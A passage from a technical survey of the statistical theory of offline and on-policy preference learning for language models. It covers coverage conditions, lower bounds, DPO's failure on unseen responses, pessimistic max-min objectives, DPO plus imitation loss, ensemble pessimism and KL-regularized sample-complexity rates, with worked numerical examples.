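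The pessimistic learner sets q = 0, so its gaps are 0 and 0.3. This choice maximizes the lowest reward, which is 0.7 with q = 0 and 0.49 with q = 0.3, but does not minimize the largest gap. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference between these objectives with an example in which choosing at random between two actions with the same worst-case gap halves that gap. The better objective depends on whether a developer cares more about missing an unknown excellent answer or about giving a bad one.

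Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a general version for linear rewards. They call a problem consistent if the feature difference between any two responses to a prompt is a weighted sum of feature differences that labellers compared. In an inconsistent problem, some change to the true reward weights alters the reward difference between two responses but not between any compared pair, so every label probability stays the same. If the rewards have no limit, adding or subtracting enough of this change makes a different response the best one. Chen and Tan conclude that for every inconsistent problem there is a second problem with the same comparisons, and that the sum of any algorithm's expected gaps on the two stays above some positive constant as n grows.

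Consistency is a demanding condition because it applies to every pair of responses. When it fails, a pessimistic learner can still have a useful guarantee if the comparisons determine the value of a good comparator policy relative to the baseline.

### The gap that no learner can avoid

When the data covers the best policy thinly, the gap can shrink, but only at a limited speed. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems with linear rewards in which

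‖E_π⋆[φ]‖_(Σ_D⁻¹) ≤ Λ,

where π⋆ is the optimal policy. The left side is the feature coverage factor from pessimistic MLE with a baseline of zero, so a larger Λ allows worse coverage. They prove that for d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n above a constant multiple of dΛ², every learner has a gap of at least

c · Λ · √(d/n)

on some problem in this family, where c is a numerical constant.

The proof uses a problem with d/3 equally likely prompts and three responses to each. The third response has a reward of zero and is the reference point for the comparisons. At each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by Δ, independently of the other prompts. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, so each prompt has about m = 6n/(dΛ²) of them. All the rewards are close to zero, so each comparison has nearly even odds, and the standard error from m comparisons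 is about 2/√m. The learner must distinguish two values that differ by 2Δ. When Δ is about 1/√m, these values are only one standard error apart, so the learner picks the wrong response at a constant fraction of the prompts and loses Δ in reward at each of them.

For example, with d = 30, Λ = 10 and 100,000 comparisons, about 200 comparisons per prompt involve the first response, and a Δ of 0.07 is hard to detect. Doubling Λ would require four times as many comparisons to keep the same gap.

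The upper bound for pessimistic MLE depends on Λ, d and n in the same way as the lower bound, so Zhu and colleagues call the method optimal up to constant factors. Those factors include 1/γ, which grows with the reward range. The proof of the lower bound uses only near-even choices, so it does not show that a wider reward range must increase the error.

### Exponential rates when one response is clearly better

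The lower bound describes the worst problem for each n, and in that problem Δ shrinks as n grows. On a fixed problem the gap can fall much faster. If labellers compare two responses whose rewards differ by 0.2, the better one wins 55% of the time. After 1,000 comparisons, the chance that the worse response has won the majority is about 0.07%. After 4,000, it is about 1 in 10 billion, while a 1/√n bound would only halve.

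Chen and Tan prove that this happens for linear rewards in general. To compare any two responses, the algorithm writes the difference between their features as a weighted sum of the feature differences between the pairs that labellers compared. It then applies the same weights to the log-odds of the observed win rates, which estimate reward differences under the Bradley–Terry model. If several sets of weights work, it uses the set that gives the least noisy estimate. It picks the response that no other beats by these estimates, without subtracting a width, so it is a greedy learner.

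Let Δ(a) be the gap between response a and the best response to the same prompt. Let V(a) measure the noise in the estimate of that gap, which grows as the relevant comparisons become rarer. For large enough n, the expected gap of the algorithm is at most exp(−n/(c·H)), where

H = the largest value of V(a)/Δ(a)² over all prompts and all responses that are not the best.

The constant c depends on the reward range. Chen and Tan also prove that no algorithm can improve the order of this exponent across all consistent problems. Pessimistic MLE lacks this exponential guarantee because its bound can fail with probability δ, and making δ as small as exp(−n/H) would require knowing H, which depends on the unknown rewards.

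This result still depends on coverage. H is a maximum over all suboptimal responses, so a rare, poor response can determine it. In the three-response example, the corresponding ratio is about 280 for A and 6,300 for C. The rate therefore depends on how well the data covers responses that no good policy would use, whereas a pessimistic guarantee does not. Near-ties also make H very large. A language model can often express the same answer in many ways, with almost equal rewards. Choosing the second-best wording loses almost no reward, but the theorem requires a unique best response and gets weaker as the second-best response's reward approaches the best one's.

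### DPO and the responses outside its data

DPO can fail even when it fits the data extremely well. Song and colleagues give an example in which the reference policy produces y₁ and y₂ but never y₃. DPO's loss depends only on how the policy's relative probability of y₁ and y₂ differs from the reference policy's. A policy can therefore move half of its probability to y₃ without changing the loss, as long as it scales down y₁ and y₂ by the same factor.

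Song and colleagues show that DPO has no guarantee even if its implicit reward is also nearly correct in absolute terms. Suppose that β = 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on both y₁ and y₂. Each then has exp(−0.1), or about 90.5%, of its optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% of the total probability goes to y₃. The KL divergence from the reference is infinite, so the penalized value is minus infinity.

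That infinity comes from the penalty. With bounded rewards, the loss in reward itself is at most 9.5% of the range. Language models also give every response some probability. If the reference gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the KL divergence would rise by about 6 nats and the penalized value would fall by about 0.6, which is still large when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof shows that a policy this bad is compatible with an accurate fit, but it doesn't show that training would find such a policy.

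PPO measures the KL divergence on the policy's own responses, so the penalty discourages the policy from producing y₃. Song and colleagues prove that PPO with a learned reward needs coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. But even at a divergence of 5 nats, a response that the new policy gives 10% of the time can have a density ratio as large as about e⁵⁰. Song and colleagues also propose HyPO, a hybrid that adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss. In their summarization experiments, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO, as judged by GPT-4, and a lower KL divergence from the reference.

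A pessimistic learner needs the data to cover only the comparator policy. But neither pessimism nor the fresh samples PPO draws add human judgements, so distinguishing the two worlds requires new labels.

### Collecting comparisons from the improving policy

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version of DPO that collects new labels in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, an annotator labels them, and DPO fits a new policy to that batch. The target is the KL-regularized optimum for the true reward. The analysis assumes that policies have the form π_ref · exp(θ·φ), rescaled to sum to one, and that the Bradley–Terry model is exact.

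Kim and colleagues measure coverage by C(r), the worst coverage of the target by any policy whose weights are within a distance r of the target's. In general, C(r) is at most e^(2r). If a first batch reduces the distance from 5 to 2.5, this bound falls from about 22,000 to about 150. The next batch is more informative and reduces the distance further. They call this the coverage improvement principle, and it needs no deliberate exploration.

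A learner that has only comparisons from the reference policy needs about C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case to estimate the weights to within ε, where R is the largest starting distance. The on-policy method needs about the larger of R²/ε² and C(R)·log(R/ε), ignoring constants and factors of the dimension. With C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.01, the on-policy method needs about 250,000 comparisons, while the learner limited to the reference policy needs about 100 million.

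The term C(R) remains because the first batch still comes from the reference policy. If that policy almost never produces the best response, the first batch contains no information about it for later rounds to use. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner starting from the reference needs about as many samples as the coverage coefficient.

Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of the responses in each batch from a fixed distribution, chosen so that the comparisons measure every response's features reasonably well. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² comparisons are then enough, whatever the coverage. But computing this distribution requires optimizing over all responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for a language model unless the features have some special structure.

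More rounds don't correct a biased annotator either. The analysis assumes that labels follow the true preferences, and Kim and colleagues note that otherwise the learned preferences converge to the annotator's. In their language model experiments, on-policy DPO outperformed offline DPO and improved steadily over the rounds.

### Does pessimism waste generalization?

Language models are useful because they generalize, so a learner that avoids every response missing from its data would give up much of their value. Pessimism with a separate width for each response has this defect, but pessimism over a structured reward class does not. Take the earlier example, in which a third of the reference policy's answers are correct, another third are polite and none are both. Let the estimated weights be w_c for correctness and w_p for politeness, and let f be the radius of the confidence set. With the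 reference policy as the baseline, the lower bounds on the advantages are

correct only: (2/3)·w_c − (1/3)·w_p − f

correct and polite: (2/3)·w_c + (2/3)·w_p − 2f.

The second bound is higher whenever w_p exceeds f. Because f shrinks like 1/√n, a pessimistic learner with enough data will choose the combination if both features are valuable. Jiang and Xie make the same point for tasks with many steps, where linear structure can reduce the coverage requirement to the single direction given by the policy's average features.

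Song and colleagues use generalization to explain why DPO training often lowers the probability of both preferred and rejected responses. If the best response is missing from the data, DPO can move probability towards it when the policy class has suitable structure, but can move probability to worse responses when it doesn't.

The pessimistic learner chooses the combination because it assumes that the two values add. If politeness makes a correct answer worse, the comparisons stay the same and the learner still confidently chooses the combination. A pessimistic learner that allows for an interaction of any size avoids the combination, even when it is the best answer.

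## Optimizing against the worst plausible reward

Pessimistic MLE values each policy by the least favourable weights in an ellipsoid, and the same idea works without linear rewards. Let 𝓡(D) be the confidence set, which contains every reward function in 𝓡 that is still compatible with the comparisons. Write

V_r(π) = E_π[r] − E_base[r]

for the advantage of a policy π over a fixed baseline policy under the reward function r. The baseline is necessary because comparisons determine only reward differences. The learner then solves a max-min problem:

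choose the π that maximizes the minimum of V_r(π) over all r in 𝓡(D).

A policy has a high minimum only if it beats the baseline by a good margin under every plausible reward function.

### One worst reward for the whole policy

Subtracting a width from each response separately is more cautious, because the worst case can then differ from response to response. Suppose a prompt has a plain answer with a known reward of 0.5, as well as a long answer and a short one. The comparisons show that the long and short answers are worth 0.6 on average, but not which length people prefer. Their rewards are therefore 0.6 + θ and 0.6 − θ, for some θ between −0.3 and 0.3. With separate widths, the long and short answers both have a lower bound of 0.3, so the learner gives the plain answer. But no value of θ makes both worth 0.3 at once. The max-min learner gives the long and short answers equally often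 and earns 0.6 on average whatever θ is.

In general, the lowest average reward over the confidence set is at least as high as the average of each response's lowest reward. The gain comes from relationships between the rewards of different responses. If the rewards are unrelated, most of the gain disappears, because a confidence set that holds for all responses at once has to be wider for each one.

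### The guarantee for general reward classes

The algorithm of Zhan and colleagues, which they call FREEHAND, builds the confidence set from the likelihood alone:

1. Find the maximum-likelihood reward r̂.
2. Keep every reward function in 𝓡 whose log-likelihood is within ζ of r̂'s, where ζ = c·log(𝓝/δ), c is a numerical constant and 𝓝 is the bracketing number of the class.
3. Return the max-min policy π̂ over the functions that remain.

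The proof is short. With probability at least 1 − δ the true reward r is in the set. Then, for any comparator π,

J(π) − J(π̂) = V_r(π) − V_r(π̂) ≤ V_r(π) − min V_r′(π̂) ≤ V_r(π) − min V_r′(π),

where each minimum is over the r′ in the set. The first inequality holds because r is one of the candidates, and the second because π̂ has the highest minimum of all policies. The right side is the amount by which the worst candidate undervalues the comparator relative to the baseline. By the definition of the coefficient C_r, this is at most C_r times the candidate's root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. Every function in the set has a small error of this kind, so

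J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C_r · κ · √(c·log(𝓝/δ)/n),

with another constant c. Here κ is again the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range. As with pessimistic MLE, the data needs to cover only the comparator, and the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline at any sample size.

The theorem assumes that 𝓡 contains the true reward, that rewards are bounded, and that the learner knows how reward differences turn into choice probabilities. It also assumes known transitions, meaning that the learner knows how each action changes the situation, as it does for language models. For tasks such as robot control, Zhan and colleagues also estimate the transitions by maximum likelihood, build a second confidence set for them, and take the minimum over both sets. This adds a term

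H · r_max · C_P · √(c·log(H𝓝_P/δ)/n),

where H is the number of steps, 𝓝_P measures the size of the class of transition models, and C_P says how much the error in predicting the next state can grow under the comparator. The reward may depend on the whole trajectory, but the learner only has to estimate the transitions one step at a time.

When labellers compare single actions instead of trajectories, Zhan and colleagues drop the worst-case step. They estimate the actions' advantages by maximum likelihood and choose the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state. In exchange, they assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare, and that one side of the comparisons covers every action in the states that the optimal policy visits.

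### Why neural rewards rule out the exact method

Zhan and colleagues describe the max-min step as "computationally hard in general". The worst plausible reward depends on the policy, so each time the policy changes, the algorithm must search again among all the networks that fit the data.

The radius ζ is also a problem because it scales with the log of the number of reward functions, which was about 11 billion for the billion-parameter network in the earlier example. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a reward function's negative log-likelihood is at most log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31 per comparison, or about 131,000 over 100,000 comparisons. Unless the constant in ζ is tiny, the set then contains every reward in the class, however badly it fits. Any departure from the baseline looks harmful under some of these rewards, so the learner would return the baseline.

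### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Zhan and colleagues suggest turning the constraint into a penalty as a practical approximation. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, prove a guarantee for a version of this idea. Let L(r) be the average negative log-likelihood per comparison. Their policy maximizes

min over r in 𝓡 of { α·[V_r(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }.

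(They write η for the weight α.) The minimum is now over every reward function in the class, but a reward that fits the labels badly raises the objective. When α is close to zero, the minimum is at the maximum-likelihood reward, and the learner is greedy apart from the KL penalty. A larger α allows a worse fit and so makes the learner more pessimistic.

A sketch of the argument, leaving out the KL term, shows what the penalty costs. Let r′ be the worst reward for the comparator π, and let x be its root-mean-square error on the compared pairs. The two inequalities from the previous proof now give

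J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [V_r(π) − V_r′(π)] − [L(r′) − L(r)]/α.

The first bracket is at most C_r·x. The second is at least m·x² − s, where m depends on the reward range and s is label noise of order log(𝓝/δ)/n. The largest value of C_r·x − m·x²/α over all x is α·C_r²/(4m), so

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ α·C_r²/(4m) + s/α.

The best α is proportional to 1/C_r, and it would make the bound proportional to C_r, as in Zhan and colleagues' theorem. But the learner does not know C_r. Setting α proportional to 1/√n without it leaves C_r² in the bound. With β = 1/√n, Liu and colleagues' theorem is

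J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/√n) · [ (√6/4)·(1 + e^R)²·(C_r² + 1)·√(log(𝓝/δ)) + KL(π‖π_ref) ],

where rewards lie between 0 and R and 𝓝 is now a covering number, a similar measure of the size of the class. The gap counts only reward, so the KL penalty appears as a cost of competing with a distant comparator.

In the three-response example, the policy that always answers B has an average density ratio of 10, so C_r² is at most 4.5 if the learner compares pairs of responses from the reference policy. With R = 1, log(𝓝/δ) = 10 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is about 1.5, which is larger than the reward range. Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 2.2 million comparisons, even for such a small reward class.

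### Swapping the order gives DPO plus an imitation loss

The penalized problem still has a search over networks inside the policy optimization. Liu and colleagues remove it by exchanging the maximum and the minimum:

minimize over r the maximum over π of { α·[V_r(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }.

For a fixed r, the inner problem is the standard KL-regularized one. Its solution is π_r ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β), and its value is β log Z_r(x) for each prompt. The objective becomes

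minimize over r: α·E_base[β log Z_r(x) − r(x,a)] + L(r),

where the response a comes from the baseline. The DPO identity r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z_r then turns the bracket into

−β log π_r(a|x) + β log π_ref(a|x).

The second term does not depend on r and drops out. In L(r), the normalizer cancels between the two responses, as it does in DPO. What remains is a problem in the policy alone:

minimize over π: αβ·E_base[−log π(a|x)] + L_DPO(π).

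The first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss, which trains a model to reproduce given texts. Liu and colleagues call the method regularized preference optimization and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

The imitation loss acts as pessimism because β log Z_r − E_base[r] is the most any policy can gain over the baseline under r, after the KL penalty. If r allows a very large gain, its optimal policy seldom gives the baseline's responses and so has a high imitation loss.

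The imitation loss also limits the probability of responses outside the data, which DPO's loss alone does not constrain, as Song and colleagues' example showed. In a similar example from Liu and colleagues, the data contains one comparison, in which a was preferred to b, and a third response c is worse than both. DPO allows a policy that gives c half the time, but with the imitation term the policy always gives a. Liu and colleagues also point out that β only rescales DPO's gradient on each pair, whereas the imitation term changes the gradient's direction.

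### The swap fails when the class is not convex

The max-min and min-max problems have the same value only under conditions on 𝓡. Liu and colleagues assume that 𝓡 is compact. They also assume that for any two rewards in 𝓡 and any weighting of them, 𝓡 contains a third reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of the first two rewards' objectives for any policy. Convex classes, such as linear rewards, contain every weighted average of their members. They meet the second condition because V_r is linear in r and the loss L is convex. Networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form a convex class, since averaging two networks' outputs usually requires a larger network.

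The KL penalty also matters because it makes the optimal policy for the min-max reward unique. In the example with the long and short answers, this reward sets θ to 0, so both answers are worth 0.6. Without the penalty, always giving the long answer is then an optimal policy, although that answer could be worth only 0.3. With the penalty, the optimal policy mixes the two lengths equally if the reference policy produces them equally often.

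Huang and colleagues prove that, without convexity, DPO plus SFT has no single-policy coverage guarantee, and they call the convexity condition unrealistic for language models. A simple example, separate from their proof, shows how the failure can happen when the reward class contains only the true reward and one wrong candidate.

| Response | Probability under π_ref | True reward | Wrong candidate | Average of the two |
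|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | about 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 10⁻⁹ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Suppose the learner has 10,000 comparisons of responses from π_ref. They almost certainly contain neither C nor D, so the two candidates fit them equally well. With β = 1/√n = 0.01, as in the theorem, the optimal policy for the true reward almost always answers C, and the optimal policy for the wrong candidate almost always answers D. The DPO loss is the same for both policies because they give A and B the same relative probability. The imitation loss is lower for the second policy because A and B, though very rare under both, are about 22,000 times more likely under the second than under the first. The method therefore returns the policy that almost always answers D, whose true reward is 0.

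Always answering B earns 0.5, and its average density ratio is only 2. Even the reference policy earns 0.25. The failure occurs for any positive weight on the imitation loss. For larger datasets, it occurs with reference policies that produce C and D more rarely.

The original max-min problem gives the right answer here, which is to always answer B. That policy is worth 0.5 under both candidates, while the best mixture of C and D guarantees only 0.47. The swapped problem selects the single reward whose best policy gains less, even though that gain is not real. The swap would be harmless if the class also contained weighted averages of the two rewards. Under the equal average in the last column, no response is worth more than 0.5, and the optimal policy almost always answers B. The optimal policy for an average of two rewards is the geometric mean of their optimal policies, rescaled. A convex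 class therefore includes a policy that answers B, which the class with only two policies lacks.

Huang and colleagues note that the online counterpart of this objective does not require this condition. According to them, Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that a learner that collects its own data can reverse the sign of the imitation term and still have a guarantee for general policy classes. An optimistic learner maximizes over both the policy and the reward, and the two maximizations can be done in either order.

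### Related objectives

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) fits the reward by likelihood and adds a penalty on the value of that reward under its own optimal policy. The online version reverses the sign of the penalty. As *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the method also subtracts the value of a calibration policy, which serves as the baseline. Huang and colleagues classify the result as another form of DPO plus SFT.

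Cen and colleagues say their guarantees match the rates of reinforcement learning with explicit uncertainty estimates. But Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that the offline bound still contains an all-policy coverage term.

Ji and colleagues obtain a single-policy guarantee in a 2024 paper on self-play with an adversarial critic. According to Barla and colleagues, the method takes more computation than DPO because it has to generate new responses from the successive policies during training. These responses need no labels, so the learning problem remains offline.

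### Fine-tuning the reward against best-of-n sampling

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, keep a separate reward model and drop the KL penalty, which they consider more pessimism than the problem requires. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), restricts the inner maximum to policies that use best-of-n sampling from a fixed base model:

minimize over r the maximum over best-of-n policies π of { α·V_r(π) + L(r) }.

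Among all best-of-n policies with the same base model and the same n, the one that selects responses with r has the highest average r. The inner maximum therefore requires only sampling. PET starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats three steps:

- It draws n responses to each prompt in a batch and selects the one with the highest current reward.
- It computes the average reward of the selected responses minus that of responses from a reference policy, and adds the weighted loss on the comparisons.
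- It takes a gradient step on the reward model to reduce the total.

Responses that score highly without support from the comparisons thus lose reward.

Xu and colleagues' bound is the same as Liu and colleagues' without the KL term, and it applies to comparators that are best-of-n policies. Their coverage coefficient omits the square root in Zhan and colleagues' definition. This is probably a slip, because without the square root the coefficient would usually be infinite in a class with rewards arbitrarily close to the true one. The theorem lists no convexity condition, but it appears to need one.

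A variant of the table above shows this. Suppose the data contain only A and B, but the base model for best-of-n, which did not produce the data, outputs C and D 10% of the time each. The class also contains a third reward function that ranks B highest but predicts the labels badly, so that the best-of-n policy that picks B counts as a comparator. With enough comparisons, PET eliminates this third function because it fits poorly. It then selects the wrong candidate over the true reward, because the wrong candidate's maximum is 0.9 instead of 1. With n = 64, the learned policy answers D more than 99% of the time, although the data cover B.

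If the base model did produce the data, the problem is much milder. Best-of-n sampling keeps density ratios at or below n, so the data cover every policy the learner could output. It also keeps the KL divergence from the base model below log n, which is about 4.2 nats for n = 64. Xu and colleagues' full pipeline, however, trains a policy against the fine-tuned reward using PPO with no KL penalty. That policy can move much further from the base model, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

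### Agreement among policies trained on separate data

Barla and colleagues study datasets whose responses came from an unknown source. UltraFeedback, for instance, contains answers from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and outsiders cannot compute the probabilities that GPT-4 gives its own answers. Huang and colleagues' method assumes that the reference policy produced the data. DPO plus SFT requires less than Barla and colleagues suggest, because its imitation loss needs only samples from the baseline, which the dataset's preferred responses provide.

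Their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), replaces the worst reward in a confidence set with the worst of L separate estimates:

1. Split the comparisons into L disjoint subsets of equal size.
2. Train one policy on each with a modified DPO loss that needs a smaller reward gap to explain the same win rate. In the analysis, the shift amounts to adding two losses to each winner's record. If a response won 7 of 10 comparisons, the estimated gap falls from 0.85 to 0.34.
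3. For each prompt, subtract from each policy's implicit reward its average over the responses in the other subsets, so that the L rewards share a common zero point.
4. Give each response the lowest of its L rewards, and use the KL-regularized optimum for that reward.

The reference policy cancels in the last step. Writing ζ_ℓ for the average subtracted in step 3, divided by β, the final policy is

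π_out(a|x) ∝ min over ℓ of π_ℓ(a|x)·exp(−ζ_ℓ(x)),

so a response is likely only if all L policies make it likely. Computing the normalizer would require a sum over all responses, but rejection sampling avoids it. The sampler draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that is high when the others agree. The more the policies disagree about a prompt, the more draws this takes. A faster version applies the minimum to each token, which only approximates the policy in the theorem.

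Splitting the data makes the estimates independent. If each estimate falls at or below the true reward gap with probability at least a quarter, all L of them are too high with probability at most 0.75^L. Barla and colleagues' theorem uses L = (7/2)·log(|X||A|²/δ), rounded up, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and responses. This is just large enough to keep the probability of such a failure for any prompt and pair of responses at or below δ. More subsets would leave less data for each policy and increase the error. For three responses to one prompt and δ = 0.1, L is 16. For answers of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, it would be more than 7,000, but ensembles of two or three were enough in Barla and colleagues' experiments.

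With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap to any comparator, with the KL penalty counted in the value, is at most of order

√( C^π · e^(R_max) · |X||A|² · log(1/δ) / n ),

up to logarithms and powers of R_max, the largest reward. Here C^π is the comparator's average density ratio relative to the unknown data source. The learner needs to know neither the source nor C^π. But the factor |A|² makes the bound empty for language models, because it is about 10⁸⁹⁵ for those 100-token answers. The bound is tabular, meaning that what the learner finds out about one response says nothing about another.

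Barla and colleagues overstate the difference between DPO plus SFT and PEPO when they calculate that the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the fourth power of C^π for DPO plus SFT and to the first power for PEPO. They substitute C^π for the coefficient C_r in Liu and colleagues' theorem. Their comparison assumes that both compared responses come from the same source as the baseline, in which case C_r² is at most (C^π − 1)/2 and the requirement for DPO plus SFT grows with the square of C^π.

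The theorem's second bound falls like 1/(βn) instead of 1/√n but depends on the comparator's largest density ratio. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the source of the data is unknown.

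## How many samples the KL-regularized objective needs

PEPO's bound of order 1/(βn) scores a policy by its reward minus the KL penalty. Under that score, the gap to the best policy can shrink like 1/n, so a hundred times as many labels make it a hundred times smaller. A gap in reward alone shrinks like 1/√n in the worst case, so the same labels make it only ten times smaller. Write

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

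for the penalized value, and let π* be the policy that maximizes it under the true reward. The penalized gap of a learned policy π̂ is J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂).

### Why a small reward error costs so little

In the three-response example with β = 0.1, π* answers B about 45% of the time and A almost all the rest. A learner that overestimates B's reward by 0.1 and makes no other error answers B 69% of the time and loses 0.012 in penalized value. If the overestimate is ten times smaller, at 0.01, the learner answers B 48% of the time and loses 0.00012, about ninety times less.

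The penalized value has a smooth peak at π*, so the loss near π* grows with the square of the distance from it. The distance between π̂ and π* grows in proportion to the reward error, so the loss grows with the square of that error. Without the penalty, the value is linear in the policy's probabilities, so the best policy usually puts all its probability on one response. If the rewards of two responses differ by slightly less than ε, an error of ε can make the learner choose the worse one and lose almost ε in reward.

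Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, turned this into a bound. For a single prompt, the argument has four steps:

1. The identity that gave the optimal policy for r̂ also holds for the true reward r. It says that the penalized gap of any policy π equals β·KL(π‖π*).
2. Let e = r̂ − r be the error. As t goes from 0 to 1, the reward r + t·e moves from the true reward to the estimate, and its KL-regularized optimum π_t moves from π* to π̂.
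3. The penalized gap of π_t grows at the rate η·t·Var(e), where the variance is over responses from π_t.
4. By the mean value theorem, the gap at t = 1 equals this rate at some intermediate point γ.

Since t is at most 1 and a variance is at most the mean square,

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ η · E_πγ[e²],

where π_γ is the policy at that point. For small errors the gap is close to (η/2)·Var(e), with the variance taken under π*. An error that is the same for every response has no variance and costs nothing.

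Earlier analyses, including that of Xiong and colleagues, used only the fact that π̂ maximizes the estimated objective. The penalty then drops out, leaving the greedy learner's bound from the earlier sections, which is linear in the error. With enough coverage, the fitted reward has a mean squared error of order 1/n. The linear bound therefore falls like 1/√n and the quadratic bound like η/n.

When the objective is reward alone, the hardest problems contain near-ties, where choosing the wrong response loses the whole difference Δ. With the KL penalty, π* gives two nearly tied responses almost the same relative probability as π_ref does, so mistaking which one is better lowers the objective by only about ηΔ².

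### From all-policy to single-policy coverage

The quadratic bound averages the error over responses from π_γ, which the learner doesn't know. Zhao, Ye and colleagues therefore assume that the data covers every response. On any response, the squared difference between any two rewards in the class must be at most D² times its average over responses from π_ref. The penalized gap of a greedy learner is then of order η·D²·log(𝓝)/n, where 𝓝 measures the size of the reward class.

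Their own algorithm needs fewer labels because it collects them in two stages. It first fits a reward to about η²D² labels on responses from π_ref, which brings the error on every response below 1/η. The optimal policy for this reward gives each response a probability within a constant factor of its probability under π_γ. The algorithm then collects about η/g more labels on responses from this policy, where g is the target gap, and refits the reward to all the data. With η = 20, D² = 1,000 and g = 0.001, and ignoring constants and the class size, the two stages need about 420,000 labels, compared with about 20 million if all the responses came from π_ref. The second stage uses new human judgements, so the method is not offline.

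Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove that, for any learner, some problem requires at least about log(𝓝)·min(η/g, 1/g²) labels. Without the penalty, the requirement would scale as 1/g², so the penalty helps when g is below 1/η. For Bradley–Terry comparisons with rewards between 0 and B, their upper bounds contain the usual exponential factor, exp(B).

Pessimism removes the need to cover every response. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, subtract a width from the fitted reward, so that with high probability e is at most zero everywhere. They then ask how the average squared error changes as t increases. Its rate of change is

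η · Cov(e², e),

with the covariance over responses from π_t. When every e is zero or negative, a larger e² goes with a lower e, so the covariance cannot be positive. The average squared error is therefore highest at t = 0, where the policy is π*, and

J_β(π*) − J_β(π̂) ≤ η · E_π*[e²].

A pessimistic learner moves probability away from responses with large errors, while a greedy learner may move probability towards them. The bound now depends only on how well the data covers π*. The number of labels needed is of order η·D²_π*·log(𝓝)/g, where D²_π* is the average coverage factor of responses drawn from π*.

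The lower bound uses C*, the largest density ratio of π*, rather than the average ratio. Zhao, Ji and colleagues prove that every learner needs about C*·log(𝓝)·min(η/g, 1/g²) labels on some problem. Earlier work had shown only that the number of labels must be at least of order C*, not that C* multiplies the other factors.

The KL penalty itself keeps C* finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio π*/π_ref = exp(η·r)/Z is at most exp(η), which is about 22,000 at η = 10 and 485 million at η = 20.

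Zhao, Ji and colleagues checked the rate in simulations with two responses, using the hard problems from their proofs. The penalized gap fell roughly in proportion to 1/n and was larger when coverage was worse. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a reference policy that put extra weight on one digit produced a larger gap than a uniform one, and the difference shrank as the sample size grew. These tests measure the penalized gap, so they do not show that true reward improves at the same rate.

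### KL-PCB and its two regimes

The upper and lower bounds above use different coverage coefficients. With S prompts and A responses, D²_π* can be as large as SA·C*. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* closes the gap up to logarithms, for finite S and A and labels like those in the three-response example. Its algorithm, KL-PCB (KL-regularized pessimistic contextual bandits), starts from the same lower bounds r̲ = r̂ − b that chose B in that example. It then returns the KL-regularized optimum for them,

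π̂ ∝ π_ref · exp(η·r̲),

which is a mixture instead of a single response. With δ = 0.1 and η = 10, the algorithm answers B 26% of the time, compared with 45% for π*, and loses 0.008 in penalized value.

When the widths hold, r − r̲ lies between 0 and 2b, so the quadratic and linear arguments give two bounds on the penalized gap:

4η · E_π*[b²] and 2 · E_π*[b].

The quadratic bound is smaller than the linear bound once the widths on the responses that π* uses are below about 1/(2η). In the example, that threshold is 0.05 and B's width is 0.13, so the quadratic bound (0.34) is still larger than the linear bound (0.16), and the fast rate gives no advantage. B would need about 6,600 labels, up from 1,000, to bring its width below the threshold.

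To get a rate from these bounds, note that response a to prompt x receives about n·ρ(x)·π_ref(a|x) labels. Replacing π_ref by its lower limit π*/C* and summing over all prompts and responses gives, up to logarithms,

gap ≲ η·SA·C*/n when n is above about η²·SA·C*,

gap ≲ √(SA·C*/n) when n is below it.

The two expressions are equal at n = η²·SA·C*, where each equals 1/η, the penalty strength β. For S = 1, A = 3, C* = 10 and η = 20, this gives n = 400 × 30 = 12,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

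| Labels | √(SA·C*/n) | η·SA·C*/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 12,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 48,000 | 0.025 | 0.0125 |
| 1,200,000 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

The guarantee is the smaller number in each row. Increasing the labels from 3,000 to 12,000 halves the guarantee, and increasing them from 12,000 to 48,000 divides it by four.

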